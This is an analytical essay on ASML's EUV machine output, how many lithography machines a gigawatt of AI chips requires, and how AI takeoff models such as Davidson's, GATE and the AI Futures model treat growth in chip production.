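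ASML's plans for EUV machines have risen quickly. In mid-July 2026, Live in the Future summarised a Reuters analysis that gave 48 machines for 2025 and targets of 60 for 2026 and 80 for 2027. ASML was supposed to be able to make at most 90 a year without more factory space.

Two days after the Reuters analysis appeared, ASML (2026) announced higher numbers. It said it could make around 65 low-NA machines, the standard kind, in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027, and was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts these percentages to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

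By October that was no longer enough. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). (Fouquet also called 65 machines an increase of more than 50% on 2025, whereas 65 is only 35% more than 48. The 48 may include some high-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer detail.)

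Fabs keep using EUV machines for many years, so capacity and annual shipments can grow at different rates. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 of these machines in early 2026. The table starts from 275 at the end of 2025 and assumes that chipmakers retire none. ASML has not announced plans for 2029 or 2030, so the last two rows keep shipments at the 2028 level.

| Year | Machines shipped | Growth in shipments | In use at year's end | Growth of the fleet |
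|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | – | 275 | 1.21× |
| 2026 | 65 | 1.35× | 340 | 1.24× |
| 2027 | 85 | 1.3× | 425 | 1.25× |
| 2028 | 110 | 1.3× | 535 | 1.26× |
| 2029 | 110 | 1.0× | 645 | 1.21× |
| 2030 | 110 | 1.0× | 755 | 1.17× |

Through 2028, the fleet of lithography machines grows at the low end of the range that forecasters assume for later years. It can keep growing that fast only if ASML keeps raising its output. Growth of 1.25× a year would require about 134 new machines in 2029 and about 167 in 2030, and the 2030 figure is three and a half times the number added in 2025.

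Faster machines increase capacity growth. The current model can expose 230 wafers an hour under standard test conditions. Its successor, which ASML will introduce in small quantities in 2027, can expose 260, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Live in the Future puts the average for machines in use at about 200. If ASML ships the 230-wafer model until the end of 2027 and the 260-wafer model in 2028, the number of exposures the fleet can make grows about 1.29× a year over the three years, instead of 1.25×.

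Upgrades to older machines could add to this. Live in the Future estimates that an upgrade can raise an older model's throughput by 30% to 40%. If half of the machines in use at the end of 2025 were upgraded by 2028, growth would be about 1.32× a year. Chipmakers are already buying upgrades in large numbers. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than the company had expected, mainly because of upgrades.

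But newer processes need more exposures per wafer. A 5 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine 10 to 14 times, and a 3 nm wafer about 20 times. The average is about 15 for the mix of leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. If it rose to 18 by 2028, and exposures grew 1.29× a year, wafer output could grow only about 1.21× a year.

Memory makers also buy lithography machines, and accounted for 51% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, up from 30% a quarter earlier. AI needs the extra memory, but machines in memory fabs don't increase the supply of processor wafers.

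High-NA machines will probably make little difference before 2030. Intel already uses them in production and Samsung plans to start in 2028, but TSMC is waiting until about 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

### How many machines a gigawatt takes

Patel estimates how much data-centre capacity EUV machines can support. By his estimate, a gigawatt (GW) of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer needs 20 passes through an EUV machine, which makes 1.1 million passes. The DRAM wafers, at about five passes each, and the 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Memory accounts for roughly 40% of that total.

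Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Making a gigawatt of chips in a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He expects ASML's output to reach 100 machines a year by 2030, which would bring the total in use to about 700. If all of them made only AI chips, they could make enough for 200 GW a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 180 machines.

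The result depends heavily on the number of wafers per hour. The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

| Assumption | Machines per GW a year | Output from 700 machines (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures, before rounding | 3.4 | 207 |
| Every machine is 13% faster | 3.0 | 234 |
| 3 nm wafers need 25 passes, not 20 | 3.8 | 182 |
| 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year | 1.4 | 490 |
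| Half the machines work for AI | 3.4 | 103 |

A reader of SemiAnalysis's article on the wafer shortage raised the same problem in a forum discussion. ASML's specifications for recent models run from about 165 to 220 wafers an hour, so Patel's 200 GW might be 400 to 500 GW. The reader wondered whether TSMC uses a higher dose of light than ASML does in its tests, which would lengthen each exposure and reduce the number of wafers processed per hour.

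Actual wafer output suggests that Patel's rate is closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, which would have needed about 57 million EUV passes. Live in the Future uses the 200-wafer average and calculates that the world's machines can make 392 million passes a year, about seven times as many. For that to be right, memory and older processes would have to use almost six times as much EUV capacity as leading-edge processors, or many machines would have to sit idle while chipmakers were asking for more. At Patel's rate, the same machines could make about 165 million passes a year, which leaves a much more plausible amount for memory and older processes. The comparison is rough, but it makes 490 GW a year look very unlikely.

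*Europe 2031* builds on Patel's estimate. Juijn and colleagues assume about 700 EUV machines by 2031, which gives their upper limit of 780 to 870 GW if every machine is used for AI chips. This limit is a six-year total, whereas Patel's 200 GW is annual output. If the number of machines rises steadily from 275 to 700 over the six years, it averages just under 490, and 490 × 6 ÷ 3.5 = 840 GW, which is within their range.

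ASML's newer plans raise that limit. With 110 machines a year from 2028, chipmakers would have about 865 by the end of 2031, enough for roughly 930 GW over the six years. The *Europe 2031* forecast of 373 GW is about 40% of that. *Europe 2031* forecasts that data centres will add about 73 GW in 2031, for which AI would need about 255 machines, less than a third of the total. EUV could still limit AI chip production if phone, PC and server makers kept most of the capacity.

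The limit matters more for forecasts that assume faster growth. Juijn and colleagues expect data centres to add about 36 GW in 2026. If those chips took as much EUV capacity per gigawatt as Rubin, they would need about 125 of the roughly 300 machines in use during the year, or about 40%. The true share is probably lower, because many of the chips are Blackwells made at 5 nm. AI chip production could then grow about 2.4-fold by taking over the rest of the machines. After that it could grow only as fast as EUV capacity, and Patel's path from 275 machines to 700 in five years amounts to 1.2× a year, not counting any gains in machine speed.

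### Could suppliers expand faster?

Money should not be the obstacle to making more EUV machines. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for EUV machines with little effect on their total costs. ASML has been slow to raise prices, but it has now agreed increases with its main customers that will take full effect from 2028.

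Estimates of what ASML can make have also proved too low. In July it was thought to be able to make at most 90 machines a year without more factory space. Days later ASML was considering about 110 for 2028 and, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), didn't expect to need new clean rooms. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* says JPMorgan analysts then met ASML's finance chief and reported that the company was looking at ways to exceed 110. In September ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, which could support later growth.

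TSMC also has a strong incentive to expand. C.C. Wei told investors on an October call that the company did not intend to leave business to others. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers saw the call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. With that power, TSMC can ask customers to share the risk of building new fabs.

New competitors could build fabs. The most prominent project is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant, but the two sides have not reached an agreement. Terafab would have to buy EUV machines from ASML. By Patel's figures, a fab processing 100,000 3 nm wafers a month needs about 40 of these machines, more than half of ASML's output for 2026. Until ASML can make more, a new fab would mostly get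 machines that would otherwise go to TSMC, Samsung, Intel or the memory makers.

Another way around the shortage is to make AI chips in older 7 nm fabs, which can work without EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested that this might add 50 to 100 GW. Patel thinks it could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but probably not on a large scale. AI models run on many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so splitting the work among more, weaker chips wastes a lot of their performance. He notes that Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper at running some models, though its raw computing speed is only two or three times as high. But as Patel also notes, Nvidia makes both generations with the same process family, so that gap comes from chip design and networking. Nvidia could build some of those improvements into a new 7 nm chip, so Patel's example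 is weak evidence against the idea.

The better argument against rapid expansion is that suppliers have good reasons to be cautious. An EUV machine lasts a decade or more, so ASML's sales depend on how fast chipmakers expand, not on how many chips they make. With 535 machines in use at the end of 2028, chipmakers would buy 134 more to expand by 25% the next year, but only 54 to expand by 10%. In the slower case, ASML's sales would be 60% lower even though chip production was still growing. If ASML had built factories for 170 machines a year, most of that capacity would sit idle. Chipmakers had the same problem with idle capacity in the slump of 2008 and 2009.

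The same logic applies to ASML's suppliers. According to Patel, each company in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for because it doubts that the boom will last. He estimates that Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work, and it can't quickly train more. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, and any one that makes an essential part can hold up the rest. Trumpf, which makes the lasers, told Reuters that it was ready to meet ASML's needs for the next three years. That covers the plans through 2028, but not continued growth of 25% or 30% a year after that.

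Caution has already left TSMC unprepared. SemiAnalysis describes it as "caught flat-footed" by the surge in demand for 3 nm wafers. ASML's customers have since become more willing to commit, and some now want to order EUV machines for 2029 and even 2030. Chipmakers have told ASML that they expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Firm orders that far ahead would give ASML and Zeiss a reason to build factories that they would not build on the basis of a forecast. ASML will update its long-term outlook in June 2027, early enough to affect how many machines chipmakers have in 2030.

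## What do models of AI takeoff assume about chip production?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to doing practically all of it. Models of takeoff simulate a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and economic growth, which in turn produce more and better AI. Chips are part of the loop, but none of the models below tracks the number of fabs, EUV machines or wafers. One lets chip production grow about 1.25× a year, another allows any growth rate at a steeply rising price, and a third leaves out the effect of AI on factories. The highest growth rates, with physical output doubling every year, come from data on the whole economy rather than on the chip industry.

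### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it.

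Developers can close that gap with more chips, better chips, better software, or a larger share of the world's chips in one training run. Davidson expects investment to jump after "wake up", the moment when governments and large companies realise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. In the simulation, wake up happens once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work, according to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. From then on, buyers will pay for as many chips as manufacturers can make, so the speed of factory expansion limits how fast the chip supply grows.

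Davidson gives continuous growth rates, in which a rate *r* corresponds to a growth factor of e^*r* a year. The table converts them.

| What grows after "wake up" | Continuous rate | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced worldwide | 22% | 1.25× |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest training run | 75%, until it reaches a cap | 2.1× |
| Computing power per chip | about 25% at first, eventually up to 88% | 1.3×, eventually up to 2.4× |
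| Software efficiency | 31% | 1.4× |

The first row is nominally spending on chips, but Davidson treats it as the number of chips and ignores price rises. Growth below 10% (1.1×) or above 40% (1.5×) would be surprising.

Davidson's figures for the second row are inconsistent. One passage gives 110%, or 3× a year, but the Open Philanthropy summary equates "3X per year" with a rate of 72%, which is about 2.1×. The worked examples use the slower rate, at which a tenfold increase in the share takes about three years instead of the two it would take at 3× a year.

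A training run's share is capped at about 10% of all the computing the world's chips could do in a year. One developer could reach that cap by using 30% of the chips for four months. Epoch AI later estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of AI chips while it lasts, so using 30% would still make a run of the same length 12 times bigger. Davidson's fastest scenarios require no new fabs, because one company makes its largest training run 100 times bigger by buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia.

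Davidson's model represents fabs mainly through the constant growth rate of 22% a year. It also includes a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, because a new design may need a new or upgraded fab. The industry's size does not slow its growth until the world spends 10% of its output on computing, or about $10 trillion a year. At 22% a year, even the whole chip industry, with revenue of about $550 billion when Davidson wrote, would take 13 years to reach that level.

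In the model, AI can speed up chip production by making the economy grow faster. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, the Open Philanthropy summary adds the same 4 percentage points to growth in spending on the largest training run. Once that run has reached its maximum share, the extra growth has to come from more chips, so their growth rises from 1.25× to 1.3× a year. If GDP grew 30% a year, the same rule would give 1.6×. The model therefore assumes that chip production can keep pace with faster economic growth, but doesn't examine how.

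### Where the 1.25× comes from

Davidson looked for cases in which an industry had expanded about as fast as it could.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab, 2 to 5 years | 14–35% | 10–25% |

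Davidson considers the first row the least informative and averages the midpoints of the other three: (22.5 + 25 + 17.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 22%.

None of this evidence measures wafer capacity. TSMC's revenue growth includes price rises. Its wafer capacity grew 1.13× a year (a continuous rate of 12%) from 2009 to 2014, its fastest five-year growth since 2009. Using that rate instead of the revenue figure lowers the average to 18%, or 1.2× a year.

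The munitions figure is also doubtful. Davidson acknowledges that chipmakers can't convert existing factories as wartime manufacturers did, but still gives munitions a third of the weight. If we exclude munitions and use TSMC's capacity instead of its revenue, the average is 15%, or 1.16× a year.

The last row assumes that the number of fabs can double in the time it takes to build one, as if each existing fab supplied the expertise for another. Davidson calls this aggressive. TSMC's capacity grew by an average of 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and at that rate it would take nine years to double. That growth reflects what TSMC chose to build rather than the most it could have built, so it doesn't disprove the assumption, but there is no example of a chipmaker doubling its number of fabs in the time it takes to build one.

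Davidson also considered the growth of AI chip sales, about 30% a year at the time, but sensibly gave it little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips. AI chip output has since grown much faster than 1.25× a year, partly because AI chips have taken a larger share of leading-edge wafers. Davidson's 1.25× figure is better compared with growth after that share stops rising, which Dean also put at around 1.25× to 1.3× a year.

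*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth*, an essay that draws on knowledge of the semiconductor industry, criticises models like Davidson's for treating some of their most important parameters too briefly. The criticism is fair here, because Davidson describes the investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says chip production deserves much more attention.

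### How much of the takeoff depends on fabs

The weak evidence for 1.25× has little effect on Davidson's main result. With best-guess inputs, the model's takeoff lasts about five years, during which growth of 1.25× a year triples chip output. Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes just over 13 doublings, and tripling chip output provides about one and a half of them. Even growth of 40% a year, the top of Davidson's range, would provide fewer than three. The rest have to come from better software, better chips and a larger share of chips for the biggest training run.

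The assumption about better chips is bolder than the one about more chips. Davidson estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022. If research spending grew 17% a year for long enough, computing power per dollar would grow

5.2 × 17% ≈ 88% a year

or 2.4×. In Davidson's own data, the fastest growth over a long period was 61% a year, or 1.8×, between 1970 and 2008.

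Reaching the extreme rate of 88% would take more than ten years, because cumulative spending includes all past research and a larger annual budget raises it slowly. The model also reduces the returns to research as chips approach physical limits. The extreme rate therefore matters little in a five-year takeoff unless AI does much of the research. The model includes this possibility, and AI automation as a whole shortens the best-guess takeoff from about 12 years to five.

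### GATE makes speed expensive

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment. The planner can invest in chips, in research on hardware and software, or in ordinary machines and buildings. AI automates more work as computing power grows.

GATE has no fixed growth rate for chips. Instead, computing power costs more when the planner tries to add it quickly:

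cost relative to frictionless buying = ((1 + *a*·*x*)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χ*·*a*·*x*)

Here *x* is the computing power added per year as a fraction of the existing stock. The parameter *a*, measured in years, determines the growth rate at which adding computing power becomes expensive, and *χ* determines how steeply the cost rises beyond that rate. With frictionless buying, the planner pays the same price per chip regardless of the size of the order.

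For example, if *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists (*x* = 1) costs (2³ − 1) ÷ 3, or 2.3 times the frictionless price. Adding twice as much as already exists (*x* = 2) costs (3³ − 1) ÷ 6, or 4.3 times the frictionless price.

The default values are much more restrictive. GATE sets *a* at 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4, and *χ* at 4, with a range of 3 to 5. The illustration uses the lowest value in each range. GATE also assumes that 30% of computing power wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which the table's second column takes into account.

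| Added per year, as a fraction of the stock (*x*) | Growth of the stock | Cost at *a* = 1, *χ* = 3 | Cost at the defaults | Cost at *a* = 4, *χ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0× | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2× | 1.6 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 2 | 5.5× | 4.3 | 39 | 1,476 |

Doubling the world's computing power in a year thus costs 2 to 156 times the frictionless price, depending on which permitted values the user chooses. The range is so wide because there is little evidence to narrow it. The default for *a* comes from a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The default for *χ* reflects a judgement that the chip supply chain is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2.

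GATE sets no upper limit on how fast computing power can grow. Its optimal immediate investment of $25 trillion is 125 times the default starting investment of $200 billion a year. If the planner spent it all within a year at the default settings, computing power would initially grow only about five times as fast as with $200 billion. Faster spending therefore buys much less growth per dollar, but a planner who expects AI to be valuable enough will still choose it.

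In GATE, the planner gets computing power as soon as it pays, whereas a real fab takes some time to build however much is spent. The formula also depends only on how fast the stock is growing now, so years of steady investment in fabs and suppliers don't make the next expansion cheaper. AI doesn't change *a* or *χ* in the model. It makes the world richer, so the planner can afford higher costs, and it can make research more productive, but it doesn't speed up fab construction.

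### Testing GATE against 2025

GATE's default inputs imply that the stock of computing power was growing about 2.7× a year at the start of 2025. The planner invests $200 billion a year, and each dollar buys enough hardware for 10¹⁸ operations a year. The starting stock can perform 10²⁸ operations a year, if GATE's figure for the computing power available to run AI stands for the whole stock. Without friction, the planner could add 20 times the existing stock in a year. With the default friction,

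((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 = 20

which gives *x* = 1.28. Subtracting the 30% lost each year leaves a continuous growth rate of 98%, or 2.7× a year. Later growth depends on how much the planner chooses to invest.

This appears to match actual growth well, since the stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, but the match depends on GATE's very small starting stock. Chip designers had sold about 6.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, which could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations a year, 20 times GATE's starting figure. *GATE* cites similar estimates for the world total, then divides by ten because AI developers could not use all of it.

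With the larger stock, the same $200 billion would make computing power grow by less than 10% a year. Doubling the budget would raise growth to only about 1.2× a year. The default adjustment costs are therefore far too high for 2025, when computing power grew quickly and a dollar bought more of it than the year before.

They may be more realistic for the years after AI has used up spare wafer capacity. Rapid growth could become much more expensive once making more chips requires new fabs and more EUV machines. GATE uses the same formula before and after that point, so users who choose *a* and *χ* to match recent growth will probably underestimate the cost of later growth.

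### What the AI Futures Project leaves out

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It first uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. It then estimates when AI will match and surpass the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

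Growth in computing power is one of the model's inputs, and it can slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment or energy. But the model doesn't simulate AI speeding up hardware research or chip production. Most of the progress towards AGI in its simulations comes from software. In the fastest takeoffs, AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates without more chips.

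Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusts its results by hand to account for factors it omits. The model gives a 43% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years, which Lifland raises to 60%. Lifland raises the chance of this happening within one year only from 26% to 30%. The reasons include the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, which could keep progress going if software improvements ran out.

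Lifland's larger adjustment for three years makes sense because a new fab takes about two years to build, even when the chipmaker already has land and permits. AI could hardly add wafers from new fabs within one year, but it could add some over three. The adjustment covers several possible effects at once and gives no growth rate for factories, so it can't be compared with the historical record.

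The AI Futures Project also reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. Davidson's model originally put AGI in 2040, but with updated data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. With these earlier dates, assumptions about fabs in the late 2030s matter less, and new fabs have less time to affect the result.

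### Could physical output double every year?

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI could pay for its own expansion. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a skilled employee could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Chip production would then attract trillions of dollars. The article notes that the number of AI chips made is already doubling roughly every year. If this continued, and the world could run 270 million AI workers one year, it could run 540 million the next.

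The profits explain why companies would want more chips, but not how factories would make them. The recent near-doubling came partly from AI's growing share of wafers, and that share cannot grow indefinitely. Once it stops growing, the industry would have to build fabs far faster than it ever has to keep doubling.

A bolder argument is that AI and robots would speed up the production of everything, including fabs. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, discusses the same method and result in an interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth*. The interview describes the result as holding even under conservative assumptions and heavy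 regulation.

An invented example shows why cheap labour could have such a large effect. Suppose $1 worth of machines and buildings can produce another 70 cents' worth each year, after replacing whatever wears out. Today people consume most of what the economy produces, and a shortage of workers limits how many new machines would be useful. If robots did all the work and their owners reinvested everything, the stock of machines and buildings would grow at a continuous rate of 70% a year and double in about a year.

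Annual doubling of total output doesn't require every industry to double, so it is weak evidence about chip production. Chipmakers will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026. Doubling that number in 2027 would require ASML to deliver about 340 more, four times as many as it plans. An economy could double its output of houses, vehicles and robots while its output of leading-edge chips grew much more slowly. Chip shortages might then limit the number of robots, because robots need AI to control them.

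The Forethought interview also discusses how quickly living organisms reproduce. Their speed shows that physics allows very fast replication, but it is a poor precedent for a fab because microbes grow from simple chemicals in their surroundings, while ASML needs parts from a supply chain of more than ten thousand companies.

### Does growth speed up with experience?

*The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought essay, argues that robot production would grow quickly and that its growth would accelerate. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The growth rate would head towards infinity within six years unless something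 stopped it.

The timing of the first acceleration depends heavily on the starting growth rate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output currently doubles about every three years. At that rate, one to five doublings would take three to fifteen years. In most of that range, the first acceleration would come too late to affect chip production before 2030.

The essay supports its argument with data on how quickly industries improve. The most favourable figure comes from Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip, and implies that a fifth of a doubling in inputs halves the cost of computing. Davidson's estimate is nearly the same, at about five doublings in computing power per dollar for each doubling of research. Both figures measure improvements in chips, not growth in the number of wafers produced.

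Wafer capacity has become more expensive to build as the industry has gained experience. TSMC spent about twice as much per wafer of annual capacity from 2014 to 2023 as in the five years before. Each new process required more complex equipment. The expense was worthwhile because the wafers could do far more computing, but these figures don't suggest that fabs will get cheaper and faster to build as the industry grows.

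One reader of the essay suggested that past learning rates may not apply to superintelligent AI, which could learn more from each doubling. That is possible, but historical data can't show how much more. Another reader argued that the essay underestimated the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered automated factory, because the factory needs time to collect enough energy to build a copy of itself. For chip production, the supply of specialised machines would probably become a limit long before energy did.

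### Would AI build fabs faster?

How much AI could help expand chip production depends on whether chipmakers are short of skilled people or held back by physical processes. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that the main limit over the next decade is the supply of trained and experienced workers. They estimate that chip production is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034, though they think a large expansion is possible.

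The ceiling of 10³⁶ operations a year is too high to affect most forecasts. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations a year. If that stock grew 2.3× a year, as Epoch AI forecast, it could perform about 1.4 × 10³³ operations a year by the end of 2034, roughly 1/700 of the ceiling. To reach the ceiling by then, the stock would have to grow about 5× a year.

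If skilled workers are the main limit, AI that can do engineers' work would remove much of that limit. But an engineer who develops AI tools for a chip factory estimates that even AI that does all desk work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20% to 30% over two or three years. That would mean advanced capacity grows about 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%. After three years, chipmakers would have 8% to 11% more capacity than without the AI.

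The estimate is so low because of the physical steps involved. A wafer takes months to pass through thousands of process steps, and engineers have to run many real wafers to find out why chips fail. Concrete has to harden, and equipment needs weeks or months of testing. AI can analyse the results faster, but it can't get them before the wafers are finished. Robots would add little inside a modern fab, where machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs.

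The 20% to 30% is a guess based on experience, but a simple calculation shows what it implies. If desk work takes up a fraction *s* of the time needed to expand, and AI does that part ten times as fast, expansion speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ 10)

The table applies this factor to growth of 14% a year.

| Desk work as a share of the time | Speed-up | Growth in advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|
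| 20% | 1.2 | 17% a year |
| 25% | 1.3 | 18% a year |
| 50% | 1.8 | 25% a year |
| 90% | 5.3 | 74% a year |

The engineer's estimate is therefore consistent with desk work taking up a fifth to a quarter of the time. Reaching Davidson's 1.25× from the same starting point would require a share of about half, and doubling capacity every year would require about 96%. No source here measures the true share, which is probably higher for planning, permits and equipment design than for construction and installation.

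The calculation also assumes that the physical steps stay the same. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way to predict yields without test wafers or to print fine patterns without EUV machines. Either could speed up expansion much more than faster desk work, but nobody can estimate how likely either is from past growth in wafer capacity.

The estimated effect is almost certain to be small because the estimate covers such a short period. Chipmakers are already building most of the fabs that will produce wafers in the next two or three years, so even excellent AI planners could change little by then. Over five to ten years, AI planners could help chipmakers and their suppliers start many more projects at once. The estimate therefore applies better to a takeoff that lasts two or three years than to one that lasts a decade.

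The 14% starting point may also be too low. TSMC's shipments of leading-edge wafers grew by about a third a year from late 2023 to late 2025, well above the 18% in the estimate. Price rises and idle lines coming back into use may account for part of that growth. Still, high demand can evidently raise output faster than the 14% trend, at least briefly.

AI could increase the number of working chips sooner by improving yields. Perfect yields are unrealistic, and the gain could happen only once, but it could exceed the extra 8% to 11% of wafer capacity in the engineer's estimate.

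Robots could help more with building fabs than with running them, but manufacturers would first have to make enough robots. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. It expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but robot output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new robot factories open.
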